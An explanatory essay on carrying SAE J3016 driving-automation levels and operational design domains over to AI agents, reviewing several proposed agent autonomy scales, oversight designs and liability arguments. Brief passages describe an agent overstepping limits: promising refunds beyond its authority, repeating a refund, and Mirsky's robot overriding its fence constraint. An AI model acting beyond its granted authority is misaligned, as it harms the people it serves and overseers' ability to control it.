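# Transferring driving-automation levels and operational design domains to AI agents

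## Driving-automation levels, operational design domains and AI agents

SAE J3016 is the standard vocabulary for driving automation. Its best-known part is a scale of six levels, numbered 0 to 5, that divide the work of driving between a person and a system. It also defines the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which a manufacturer designed an automated feature to function, such as certain roads in dry weather and below a certain speed. Describing most features requires both a level and an ODD.

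Now that language models act through software as well as answer questions, engineers and policy writers are using this vocabulary to classify AI agents. These are systems, usually built on a language model, that pursue a goal by planning and taking actions through tools. Some proposals keep the six levels nearly unchanged, while others rank the user's role or the authority that an organisation grants to the agent. Another keeps the operating domain but drops the levels, and some critics think that any set of ranked levels is misleading. Much of the disagreement depends on what J3016 commits its users to, which is less than the familiar zero-to-five chart suggests.

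SAE International, an association of engineers and technical experts, first issued J3016, the car industry's scale of driving automation, in January 2014. It took most of the levels from a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before, and added a sixth level, full automation, and a set of supporting definitions. Human-factors researchers had already been ranking automation in steps for decades. The current edition is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), written jointly with ISO, the International Organization for Standardization. ISO's own version differs only in its number, its name and small editorial points. In September 2026 the British Standards Institution still listed that version, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), as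 current and under review. A revision begun in August 2023 has reached the stage of a committee draft, according to the German standards institute's project page, DIN's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*.

### The driving task

The scheme is based on the dynamic driving task, which SAE International defines as all the real-time functions that a driver or system must perform to operate a vehicle in traffic. SAE lists six subtasks. The first two are steering (lateral control) and accelerating and braking (longitudinal control). The third is detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response, and the fourth is carrying out that response. SAE refers to the third and fourth together as "object and event detection and response". The other two are planning manoeuvres and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn, signals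 or gestures.

The committee adopted a division of driving effort that J. A. Michon proposed in 1985. Operational effort consists of split-second corrections to steering and speed, tactical effort includes choosing when to overtake and checking the mirrors, and strategic effort consists of deciding whether, when and where to travel and by which route. The dynamic driving task includes operational and tactical effort but not strategic effort. A passenger who enters an address and then falls asleep in a Level 5 car has therefore still done the strategic part. The committee treats the choice of route as the user's even when navigation software makes some of it. The committee also allows that a fleet of driverless taxis may automate timing, routing and even the choice of destination, in line with purposes set by a human dispatcher or the fleet's operator. Such automation does not affect the level,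 since no level depends on who chose the goal.

To rank above Level 0, a system must also perform part of the driving on a sustained basis, so that a person stops doing that part. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it acts only briefly during a hazard and doesn't change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify either, because it holds a speed without responding to the car in front. A vehicle with only these functions is at Level 0.

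### The operating domain and its edge

SAE International defines a feature's operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions for which the feature was designed, including but not limited to restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road characteristics. One of the committee's examples is a driverless vehicle confined to a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. Another is a truck that collects parts from a fenced seaport and takes them along one prescribed route to a distribution centre 30 miles away. Each feature has a single ODD, however many variables it contains, and works as designed only when all of them are within bounds. A manufacturer may set these bounds for business reasons, such as revenue or risk management, rather than at the limit of what the technology can do.

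At Levels 3 and 4, the system itself must monitor its ODD and must not engage or keep operating outside it. Level 1 and Level 2 features also have ODDs, but these requirements don't apply to them, and the driver judges whether conditions suit the feature. Because some conditions change only briefly, a system that monitors its ODD must also determine when a temporary change has become an exit from it. In one of the committee's examples, a motorway feature that needs visible lane lines reaches a short stretch where they have worn away, and continues by using its map and the vehicle ahead. When the lines disappear for longer, it asks the user to take over.

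The fallback is the response to a failure that stops the system from doing its part of the driving reliably, or to an exit from the ODD. A person performing the fallback can either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, which the committee defines as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. A system performing the fallback brings the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Depending on the failure and the place, a car might pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, stop in its lane, or drive back to its depot.

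At Level 3, the fallback is a person, whom the committee calls the fallback-ready user. The system alerts this person with a request to intervene and must keep driving for at least several seconds afterwards. The user does not have to watch the road before the alert but must be receptive, which the committee compares to noticing a fire alarm when it rings without having monitored it. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee, gave a stricter reading in an interview, SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). She argued that handing over the driving during an emergency is not sensible, so a Level 3 vehicle has to manage every safety-critical and time-critical situation before passing control to the user.

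A Level 3 system may sometimes be able to reach a minimal risk condition unaided, for instance when the road has a clear shoulder, but it may not be able to on a bridge without shoulders. A Level 4 system can do so whenever the need arises. If a Level 3 user ignores the alert, many designs will still stop the car in its lane. The committee classes this as a "failure mitigation strategy", a function of the vehicle that falls outside the taxonomy, so that a crude emergency stop does not count as an automated fallback.

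The 2021 revision also distinguishes remote driving from remote assistance, which Wendling described to SAE International as one of the revision's thorniest issues. Suppose a double-parked vehicle blocks a driverless car's lane, and the car cannot pass without crossing a double yellow line. If a person in an operations centre steers round the obstacle with a joystick, that person is driving remotely, and the feature is at Level 3. If the person tells the car to pass and the car carries out the manoeuvre, that is remote assistance, and the feature remains at Level 4. SAE International allows assistance to include even giving the system revised goals or tasks. A Level 4 feature may thus depend on human judgement from time to time, as long as the human never performs the driving or the fallback.

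### The six levels

The levels follow from these definitions. The table gives the party responsible for each element while the feature is on.

| Level | Motion control | Event detection and response | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No Driving Automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver Assistance | Driver and system | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2: Partial Driving Automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
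| 3: Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Fallback-ready user | Limited |
| 4: High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

At Levels 1 and 2, the system detects and responds to some things, such as a slower car ahead, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to complete that part of the task by supervising. At Level 5, "unlimited" means that the system must be able to drive on any road in its region of the world, in any conditions in which a typically skilled driver could reasonably operate an ordinary car. A Level 5 system may therefore be unable to drive in a white-out snowstorm that would also stop a human driver, and a car that stops at the American border for legal reasons can still be at Level 5.

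A manufacturer arrives at a level by answering questions in a fixed order. J3016 bases the levels on five elements, and Tellis, in *Automated Vehicle Research (AVR) Project Deliverables*, put them as a flow chart for designers. Tellis worked at Ford and was presenting the results of a consortium of six car makers whose research J3016 acknowledges. In slightly simplified wording the questions run:

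1. Does the feature perform sustained control of steering or of speed, in response to objects or events? If not, it is at Level 0.
2. Does it control both? If not, Level 1.
3. Must the driver supervise it during normal operation? If so, Level 2.
4. Does it rely on the driver to take over when it is not operating normally? If so, Level 3.
5. Does it have a limited scope of operation? If so, Level 4; if not, Level 5.

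The third question matters most because it separates the levels at which a person drives with support from those at which the system drives. Wendling called this division a "very bright line". A car that steers, brakes and accelerates by itself on a motorway may still be at Level 2 because a person has to watch for hazards, such as an object falling off the truck in front.

Tellis used almost exactly that case to distinguish the middle levels. A car is creeping along a straight road with a traffic-jam feature on when debris drops into its path, putting the situation outside the ODD. A Level 2 version of the feature does not have to recognise the debris, because noticing it is the driver's job. A Level 3 version has to recognise that it is reaching the limit of its ODD, early enough for a person who was not watching to take over. A Level 4 version must find a safe place to stop, and must keep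 control if handing it to the driver at that moment would be dangerous. The level does not depend on the quality of the steering or the name of the function, since all three versions could be sold as "traffic jam assist".

The order of the questions also hides most of the possible combinations of answers. If motion control can take three values (neither axis, one or both) and supervision, fallback and domain can take two each, there are 24 combinations, of which the scale names six. Many of the others make no sense on a road. For example, a system that can perform the fallback but cannot detect other cars would be of little use. The six levels work because the parts of driving build on one another in a known sequence, with motion control at the bottom and fallback near the top.

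### One car, several levels

The levels in J3016 classify features, so the common phrases "Level 2 car" and "Level 4 car" have no meaning in the standard for most vehicles. SAE International describes a single car that offers adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and that the owner can also drive at Level 0 with everything switched off.

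The owner of such a car might drive to a shopping centre, turning on adaptive cruise control on the motorway to keep a set gap to the vehicle ahead. The owner still steers and watches the road, and so is still the driver. When traffic thickens, the owner engages the traffic-jam feature. The system now performs the entire dynamic driving task, and the owner becomes a fallback-ready user, who may look away but not fall asleep. When the jam clears, the car is about to leave the feature's ODD, so the system issues a request to intervene and the owner becomes the driver again. At the shopping centre, the owner gets out and sends the car to find a space in a designated car park. No one is on board or standing by to take the wheel, so the system must bring the car to a safe stop if something fails.

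Within an hour, the same person has held three roles and the same car has run at four levels, possibly with the same sensors and computer throughout. The car therefore has no single level. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the standard, explains that a vehicle's features may not be on, or even available, at a given moment. The committee therefore recommends clumsier wording, such as "Level 3 ADS-equipped vehicle" for a car that has the feature (ADS, for automated driving system, covers Levels 3 to 5) and "Level 3 ADS-operated vehicle" for one that is using it.

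The exception is a vehicle built to make every trip without a driver, where the feature and the vehicle have the same level. Waymo's driverless taxis are the familiar example, and *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation, what does it take* (Božović, 2026) places them at Level 4. Having no driver does not make them Level 5, because their operational design domain is limited.

Tellis defined the unit of classification differently, applying levels to the set of all functions a driver can engage at the same time, regardless of which system supplies them. Under that approach, adaptive cruise control and lane centring, each Level 1 alone, would together be Level 2. The two documents agree on the more important point that a level is meaningful only if one specifies what is switched on.

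### The limits that the committee set

J3016 contains several pages of warnings about its own use, which people who borrow its chart tend to omit. The most consequential warning concerns evidence of a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International concedes that no one can specify a complete test, or set of tests, that would conclusively identify or verify it. Poor performance does not change the level. A feature designed for Level 5 stays at Level 5 after it meets a road it cannot handle, and a prototype designed for Level 4 is at Level 4 even while a safety driver corrects it. User roles work the same way, so a Level 3 user who has fallen asleep is still the fallback-ready user.

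A level is then a kind of declaration. *Driving Automation Definitions* describes the level together with the ODD as a promise that the developer makes to the public. Something outside the taxonomy has to hold the developer to that promise. Wendling told SAE International that a company that sold a Level 2 feature as Level 3 would face serious liability and that its competitors would probably expose it. That expectation is reasonable in an industry with product-liability law, recalls and rivals who can buy the car and take it apart, but it would need some support elsewhere.

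The committee calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that the numbers are labels and a higher one does not imply that a feature is better, more sophisticated or later to arrive on the market. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have run at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 feature that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to engineer. The levels also do not measure safety, and the document imposes no requirements. A feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback does not meet the definition of Level 4, but that alone does not make it unsafe or non-compliant.

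The committee slightly overstates its case. In the table, responsibilities pass from person to system in sequence and never pass back, and the committee itself claims a "step-wise progression through the levels" in the same document. The scale is ordered by how much of the task the system takes on, not by merit or difficulty, but readers who see the numbers rise will usually assume that a higher level is better or harder to achieve.

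Fractional levels are also not allowed. Suppliers have advertised "Level 2-Plus" systems, but Wendling responded that no such thing exists, at Level 2 or any other level. A Level 3 feature that manages its own fallback in most situations is not a partial Level 4. The levels are strict because users need to know whether to watch the road, and it would be dangerous to tell them "mostly not."

The scale also combines two separate questions, how the work is divided and where the feature may operate. SAE International calls them orthogonal and gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which a manufacturer may design for high speeds only, for low speeds only or for all speeds without changing who does what. The committee says it collapsed the two axes into one set of levels "for simplicity". As a result, Levels 4 and 5 divide the work identically and differ only in domain. For Levels 1 to 4,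 the level alone is an incomplete description of a feature. "Level 4" covers both a parking feature that never leaves a garage and a taxi service that spans a city. Every feature therefore has what the committee calls a usage specification, which is a particular level within a particular ODD. J3016 covers the attributes of an ODD in far less detail than the roles, on the ground that possible domains are too varied.

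The committee declines to use the word "autonomous". In robotics and AI research, it notes, the term long meant that a system had both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. Casual use stretched it to cover any automated function, which obscured whether a so-called autonomous vehicle depends on outside communication or cooperation for important parts of its work. A system that does is better described as cooperative. In law, autonomy means self-government, and even the most advanced driving system does not govern itself, because it runs on algorithms and obeys its users' commands. The committee also discourages "control", because engineers, lawyers and the public each mean something different by it, and prefers to name the function and the party that performs it. Many of the scales since proposed for AI agents nonetheless use autonomy, the term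 the committee rejected, as their central concept.

### AI agents

The AI agents discussed here combine a model, a set of tools, a loop and some permissions. The model, usually a language model, takes in text and produces text. The tools are functions in ordinary software, such as a database search or a program that sends messages, which the model can call by writing a request in an agreed format. In the loop, the model writes a request, the surrounding program executes it and adds the result to the model's input as an observation, and the model produces the next step. This repeats until the model gives a final answer or the program halts it. The main difference from a conventional script is that no programmer fixes the number or order of the steps beforehand. Permissions determine which requests the program will execute, on whose data, and which requests need a person's approval. They separate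 an agent's capability, what it is technically able to do, from its authority, what the people responsible for it permit it to do.

An online shop might run a customer-service agent with tools for reading orders, issuing refunds and sending email. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked, the model requests the order record and receives the price, the delivery date and the card used. It then requests a refund, receives a confirmation and emails the customer. Another complaint might take one step or a dozen. The agent is capable of issuing a refund of any size, because the payment system would accept it, but the shop has authorised only refunds of up to $100 to the original card. The program holds anything larger until a member of staff approves it. Unless the shop also restricts the email tool, the agent can write to any address and promise a customer a refund that it has no authority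 to issue.

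## The case for carrying the driving levels over to agents

Describing what the shop's customer-service agent may do takes a paragraph. An insurer or regulator comparing hundreds of agents would want something shorter, such as a single number. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, point out that there is no standard way to classify agents by autonomy. Without gradations, they argue, regulators risk applying the same rules to a program that follows a fixed workflow and to one that chooses its own steps, which would overburden harmless systems or leave risky ones with too little oversight.

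Levels could also show people where their responsibility starts and stops. In a car, the line falls between Level 2, where the driver must watch the road, and Level 3, where the user may look away. With a similar line for agents, the shop's staff would know whether to read every refund before it goes out or wait until the agent calls them. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, published with the Ada Lovelace Institute, adds a commercial argument. If courts expected more care from the developers of the most autonomous agents, developers would have a reason to keep their products at a lower level by building in approval steps, for instance for payments.

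The driving levels also have a history that a new scale would lack. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel write that vehicle regulation has typically used one schema of autonomy levels, and Interface argues that UK law already moves liability from driver to manufacturer as the level rises. If so, legislators could borrow a mechanism that others have worked through. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's source is J3016 itself, which imposes no requirements, and the UK statute supports Interface's argument less than Interface assumes.

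### Earlier transfers

Researchers were already adapting the scale to other fields before the current wave of language-model agents. Eliot (2020), in *An Ontological AI-and-Law Framework for the Autonomous Levels of AI Legal Reasoning*, built seven levels for legal software and treated J3016 as the "gold standard" to adapt. Eliot justifies this partly by citing one of J3016's guiding principles, that the scale should be useful across disciplines, including law. The principle probably means only that lawyers, engineers and journalists should be able to use the same words about driving. It doesn't imply that legal reasoning can be divided into levels the way driving can.

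Eliot's Level 4 reuses the ODD by limiting software's autonomous reasoning to a limited legal domain, such as admiralty or tax law. Level 5 covers every domain, and Level 6 is superhuman. Eliot concedes that lawyers have no accepted way of dividing the law into domains. They could sort it by subject or by function, such as contracts or discovery, and a vendor could pick a subdomain so narrow that autonomy within it would be trivial. Eliot replies that J3016 also leaves the parameters of ODDs open, and that people use Level 4 anyway. This reply is partly fair, but the boundaries of a legal subdomain are harder to identify than those of a fenced seaport.

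Eliot's lower levels depart further from J3016 because they rank software by how advanced it is rather than by who does which part of the work. Level 1 is word processing, Level 2 is machine-learning predictions about cases, and Level 3 is knowledge-based systems for legal reasoning. Eliot expects vendors to argue over the boundaries and offers only a test of reasonableness to settle disputes.

Level numbers are useful shorthand only if they keep their meaning in a new field, and in two scales they did not. One, which Eliot also reprints, is a six-level scale that Yang and colleagues proposed for medical robots. At its Level 3, the robot generates strategies and a person selects or approves one. At its Level 4 ("high autonomy"), the robot makes medical decisions under the supervision of a qualified doctor. A Level 4 car needs no supervision, so a hospital manager who knew only the driving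 scale would wrongly conclude that the robot needs no supervising doctor. The other, a scale for virtual assistants by Galdon and colleagues, starts at 1 instead of 0, and its Level 4 is named "conditional autonomy", which is close to J3016's name for Level 3.

*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) stays closer to the original driving levels. Mirsky studies machines that work in teams with people and should sometimes refuse an instruction, as a guide dog refuses to cross in front of a car. At Mirsky's L3, the agent decides when to hand control back. For example, a surgical robot stitches a wound unaided but calls the surgeon when it meets unexpected bleeding. At L4, the agent has "full autonomy under constraints". For example, a warehouse robot works on its own inside a fence, but a supervisor can override it.

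Mirsky would let the robot break through the fence to carry explosives away from a fire. The fence resembles a Level 4 car's operational design domain, but the car must stay inside its domain, whereas Mirsky treats the fence as an instruction that a good teammate might override.

### Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale

Kasirzadeh (Carnegie Mellon University) and Gabriel (Google DeepMind) adapted the six levels to all kinds of agents. They define autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. The principal is whoever provides that direction, usually a person or group and occasionally another AI system. The table compares their levels with those of J3016.

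| Agent scale | What the agent and its principal do | Driving level | What the system and the person do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.0: No autonomy | The agent depends entirely on the principal and acts only as the principal dictates | 0 | The driver does all the driving |
| A.1: Restricted | The agent carries out a single task; the principal directly oversees the rest | 1 | The system helps with steering or speed; the driver does the rest |
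| A.2: Partial | The agent carries out a range of tasks; the principal stays engaged, ready to take control at any time | 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the driver supervises |
| A.3: Intermediate | The agent performs most tasks independently but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions | 3 | The system does all the driving within its ODD; the user takes over on request |
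| A.4: High | The agent performs all tasks in certain circumstances; the principal keeps oversight for when these do not hold | 4 | The system does all the driving and the fallback within its ODD |
| A.5: Full | The agent performs all tasks without oversight or control | 5 | The system does all the driving and the fallback, with no ODD limit |

The lower rows match fairly well, although J3016 divides up one task and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count several. That difference raises the separate problem of whether an agent has a single task to divide. From A.3 upwards, the two scales describe different arrangements. A Level 3 car does all the driving and then hands all of it over, while an agent at A.3 keeps working and asks the principal to settle the critical questions. This is closer to what J3016 calls remote assistance, which a Level 4 car may receive.

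Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level A.4 reduces the operational design domain to the phrase "in certain circumstances", and none of their other levels mentions circumstances. They don't specify who defines these circumstances, or whether the agent has to notice when they no longer hold, as a Level 3 or Level 4 car must.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale does not treat fallback separately, although it is the only thing that distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 in J3016. At A.4 the principal is still available when the circumstances no longer hold, so a person is again the fallback. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this situation "aberrant behaviour", a term that does not distinguish a malfunctioning agent from one that works correctly but has reached the edge of its domain. In their footnote on J3016, they note that a Level 4 car needs no driver intervention, but they leave this element out of their table.

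The omission would matter to the shop if the payment service stopped responding after the agent had requested a refund but before any confirmation arrived. One agent might freeze the order, tell the customer to expect a delay and alert staff. Another might keep retrying and refund the kettle four times before anyone checks. Both fit the description of A.4 if they handle ordinary complaints alone and staff oversee the exceptions, but only the first has reached anything like what J3016 calls a minimal risk condition.

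The top level also changes, since a Level 5 car still goes where its passenger sends it, while an agent at A.5 acts without oversight or control. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider A.5 a desirable goal unless the developer has contained the system's effects, aligned it robustly and limited what it can do.

### Efficacy, goal complexity and generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intended autonomy to be only part of the description. They add three more dimensions, each with its own scale from 0 to 5, which cover some of what the autonomy scale leaves out.

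Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. The surroundings may be simulated, like a board game, or physical. Between these is a "mediated" environment, in which the agent affects the world only through people who act on its output. The combinations give these values:

| Surroundings | Agent only observes | Constrained impact | Intermediate impact | Comprehensive impact |
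|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

Once an agent can do more than observe, each step down or to the right adds one to its value. A robot with a few limited movements therefore gets the same value as a program that fully controls a simulation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel present the values as heuristics that need refinement. They suggest measuring impact by "empowerment", a quantity between 0 and 1 that expresses how far an agent's actions can influence what it later observes, with cut-offs at 0.33 and 0.67.

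Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's three kinds of surroundings (simulated, mediated and physical) do not suit software agents very well. When the shop's agent issues a refund, the transaction is not simulated, because money moves. It is not mediated, because no person acts on the agent's output, and it is not physical, because no physical mechanism is involved. Agents with tools routinely take actions like this.

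On the goal complexity scale, an agent at GC.0 has no goal, one at GC.1 pursues a single goal directly, and one at GC.2 pursues a goal that takes a longer sequence of actions. At GC.3 an agent breaks a goal into subgoals, and at GC.4 it must balance and order many of them. At GC.5 it can generate its own goals without limit and interpret underspecified ones. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest, as a rough measure of goal complexity, the length of the tasks an agent can complete, compared with the effort they take a person. Generality runs from no ability in any domain (G.0) through one speciality (G.1), a family of related tasks (G.2), several different domains (G.3) and most human cognitive domains (G.4) to all of them (G.5).

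Together, the four scores form an "agentic profile". Three of the four profiles that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel drew up are these:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |

The Waymo car scores high on efficacy because it acts directly on the physical world and often cannot undo its actions. Its goal complexity reflects how it must balance safety, speed and passenger comfort while planning a route and obeying traffic rules. Its generality is modest because it only drives. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic released in 2024, works across more domains. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give it an efficacy score of E.3 as a compromise, because it acts mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly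 by calling other software.

AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, has the same autonomy score as a model that can operate a web browser. This is a good argument for using several dimensions, since the two systems differ clearly in efficacy and generality. Readers could miss those differences if somebody quoted the autonomy score alone, as people quote driving levels.

The autonomy scores are harder to follow. AlphaGo chooses every move of a game, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel place it at A.3 because people start and end the games and deal with technical problems. J3016 sets such tasks aside, so by its logic AlphaGo would be closer to Level 4 in a very small domain. The Waymo car receives A.4, although it may ask for human help in unusual cases, which resembles the reliance on input that defines A.3. J3016 handles the Waymo case by distinguishing remote driving from remote assistance,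 a distinction the agent scale lacks.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep one of J3016's better practices. The standard classifies features instead of cars, and they profile a particular deployment, because the same model gains efficacy when a developer gives it new tools or puts it in a more consequential setting. They therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly. The shop's agent would need a new profile once someone connected it to the payroll system.

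In a car, a higher level allows the person to pay less attention. For agents, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest increasing oversight with the level: periodic review may be enough at A.1, while an agent at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way to override it. Both positions are sensible, because a manufacturer has to earn the right to tell a driver to look away, and few agent developers have done so. But staff who assumed that agent levels work like driving levels would monitor an A.4 agent less closely than an A.1 agent.

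### Keeping the domain and the fallback

A transfer can keep the elements that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's wording drops. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) does so in a design for agents that would monitor, repair and adjust large companies' computer systems. Goujon, an executive architect at IBM in France, calls the design AAM/5C, for "Autonomic Architecture Model / 5 Capabilities". It has its own five levels, numbered 0 to 4, with no Level 5. At Level 0 the system initiates nothing, at Level 1 people trigger scripts, and at Level 2 the system recommends actions from a fixed catalogue and people decide. At Level 3 the system carries out low- and moderate-stakes actions without continuous supervision, and at Level 4 it also carries out high-stakes actions within a bounded domain.

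Goujon states that the transfer from J3016 is "not mechanical" and gives two correspondences. A policy's validity domain plays the role of the ODD, and rollback to a stable state plays the role of the fallback to a minimal risk condition.

A policy here is a set of rules that the company has written and cryptographically signed. Goujon's example is an agent that tries to change a price. The language model can only propose the change. A separate rules engine approves it if the discount is within the signed cap for that kind of product, the agent is not in quarantine, and the information behind the decision comes from a trusted component and is less than 60 seconds old. Another component then issues a single-use token, which a checkpoint verifies before the price changes. The agent may also rate how well the action fits its goals. A low rating can tighten the cap, but no rating can loosen it.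 Where no policy applies, the agent is not allowed to act. This boundary is far more definite than "certain circumstances", and the agent does not have to recognise it alone.

Before any autonomous action begins, Goujon's fallback rule requires a way to reverse it, either a saved copy of the earlier state or a tested compensating action. The target is to restore the earlier state within five minutes of detecting a problem. If an action cannot meet that condition, the system must pass it to people, however low the stakes. At Level 3 the company must also have enough staff to handle the cases that agents escalate, which turns J3016's fallback-ready user into a staffing requirement.

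Rollback is a more demanding standard than the one for cars, because a car can make itself safe by stopping on the hard shoulder, without undoing the journey. Software can sometimes undo an error, for example by restoring a database to its earlier state, but not always. The shop could probably recover a mistaken refund, but it could not unsend an email that promised one. Read strictly, Goujon's rule would require a person to approve every email the agent sends, unless the shop treated a follow-up correction as a tested compensation.

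Even this version changes what the level numbers mean. Goujon separates Levels 3 and 4 by the stakes of the action, while J3016 separates them by who performs the fallback. The evidence is also thin. Goujon presents the five-minute limit and similar figures as design targets, reports no measurements, and describes Level 4 as a research frontier. AAM/5C shows that a designer can include the ODD and the fallback in a scale for agents, but whether companies could run their systems that way is still an open question.

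### Levels and liability

Interface's proposal applies the levels to tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation without having a contract with whoever caused the harm. In a negligence claim, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and so caused a harm that a reasonable person could have foreseen. Agents make each of these points harder to prove. The developer of the base model, the company that built the surrounding software and the user who wrote the instruction may all have contributed, and possibly none of them foresaw what the agent did.

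The argument is that responsibility should follow control. A user who can steer and stop an agent can prevent harm by taking care, and can reasonably be blamed for failing to do so. As the agent becomes more autonomous, the user loses that ability and its designers become better placed to prevent harm, so liability should shift towards them. Interface ranks agents on five levels according to the breadth of their functions, who decides when and how they act, and how much access they have to outside tools and environments. It would often hold the developers jointly responsible, so that the injured person does not have to work out which of them was at fault.

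The levels would also help decide when strict liability, which applies even to a defendant who took every precaution, might be appropriate. Interface thinks agents at Levels 1 to 3 are unlikely to be dangerous enough to justify it. Whether Level 4 agents justify it depends on safeguards such as restricted domains and user approval of plans or transactions, and Level 5 agents may well justify it.

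Much of the appeal of a scale like this is that it shows where responsibility moves, but Interface is inconsistent about where this happens. In its summary, responsibility begins to shift towards developers at Levels 3 and 4. In the body of the brief, users are responsible at Levels 1 to 3, and liability moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5. The difference is considerable for a user whose Level 3 agent has placed a large order by mistake.

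### The test in the UK Act

Interface's main precedent is the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, which it says uses a classification based on levels of autonomy. But the provisions that define self-driving, set up the authorisation scheme and govern users' criminal liability contain no SAE levels or other numbered scale. They depend on whether the Secretary of State has authorised a particular feature of a vehicle, and on what the person in the vehicle is doing.

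The authorisation starts with a "self-driving test". A vehicle passes if its maker designed or adapted it to travel autonomously using a feature of the vehicle, and if it can do so safely and legally. Autonomous travel requires that the equipment control the vehicle's motion and that nobody monitor the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The Secretary of State judges this for particular locations and circumstances, so a vehicle may pass for one place and fail for another. The safety principles used in that judgement must be designed to achieve a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

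For each feature, the authorisation must then specify the locations and circumstances, how it engages and disengages, and whether its mode is "user-in-charge" or "no-user-in-charge". A public register must name an "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring the vehicle continues to pass the test. If no user is in charge, regulations can also require a licensed operator to detect and respond to problems during the journey.

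Under section 46 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a "user-in-charge" is a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not controlling it while the feature is engaged. Section 47 protects that person from criminal liability for the way the vehicle drives. Interface explains this correctly in its introduction but later gets it backwards, writing that users are liable under the Act when they are "in charge". On that basis, it assigns liability for its Level 1 to 3 agents to the users who are more clearly in charge of them.

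The immunity can end during a journey. The vehicle may issue a "transition demand" that the user take control within a set period, and the immunity ends with that period even if the user has done nothing. The user is still immune for offences that happen because the vehicle failed to deal safely with an unresponsive user, as its authorisation required. Users remain responsible for unpaid tolls, and for driving offences if they have deliberately tampered with the vehicle so that the feature runs outside its authorised conditions. They must also be fit and qualified to drive throughout. Liability can therefore pass from one party to another within seconds without any change in the car's driving level.

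The Act's two modes do not line up with the driving levels either, because one mode could include both Level 3 and Level 4 features. The official notes, quoted in the law firm SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, describe a user-in-charge feature as one that can drive itself for only part of a journey. That description fits a Level 3 motorway feature that asks its user to perform the fallback. It also fits a Level 4 motorway feature that can always stop safely by itself but cannot drive beyond the exit.

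The Act also requires more than the design intent that determines a driving level. The Secretary of State can authorise a vehicle only after concluding that it is actually capable of driving itself safely and legally. Where a feature has to issue transition demands, the requirements must aim to ensure that the car copes safely if the user ignores one. J3016 treats an emergency stop in that situation at Level 3 as outside its taxonomy.

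J3016 offers little support for using its levels in law. It describes its roles as technical, not legal, and the first guiding principle Eliot quotes is to be "descriptive and informative rather than normative". J3016 still classifies a sleeping Level 3 user as fallback-ready, but that doesn't determine whether a court should blame the user for a crash.

The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* also has no record of use yet. The government's revised text marks the authorisation scheme as prospective, meaning that it had not come into force. Carrilho's summary for Net Zero Compare, updated in September 2026, gives 2027 as the government's target for full implementation. Interface acknowledged in 2025 that there was little empirical evidence that the Act's liability rules would work as intended.

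Interface's best reply is that the Act is still a useful precedent even though it doesn't use numbered levels. The Act's definition of autonomous travel falls roughly where J3016 separates driver support from automated driving, because both depend on whether a person has to watch. A transition demand serves the same purpose as a request to intervene, and the authorised locations and circumstances closely resemble an ODD. Most importantly, the Act protects people from blame for driving they were not controlling, which is the principle Interface wants courts to apply to agents. The brief offers its levels as rules of thumb for judging reasonable care, so it does not strictly need a statute that uses them. Interface could add that courts may need finer distinctions than the Act's two modes when dealing with agents, because agents share control with their users in many different ways.

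That reply preserves the principle but gives the levels a smaller role. The Act's test concerns the person's position, so it is closer to scales that rank the user's role, such as the one by Feng and colleagues, than to a scale of the machine's autonomy. The Act also relies on an official having examined the vehicle beforehand. Interface concedes that agents have no comparable authorisation regime, so users must take more care in choosing an agent, and developers must do more to document what it can safely do.

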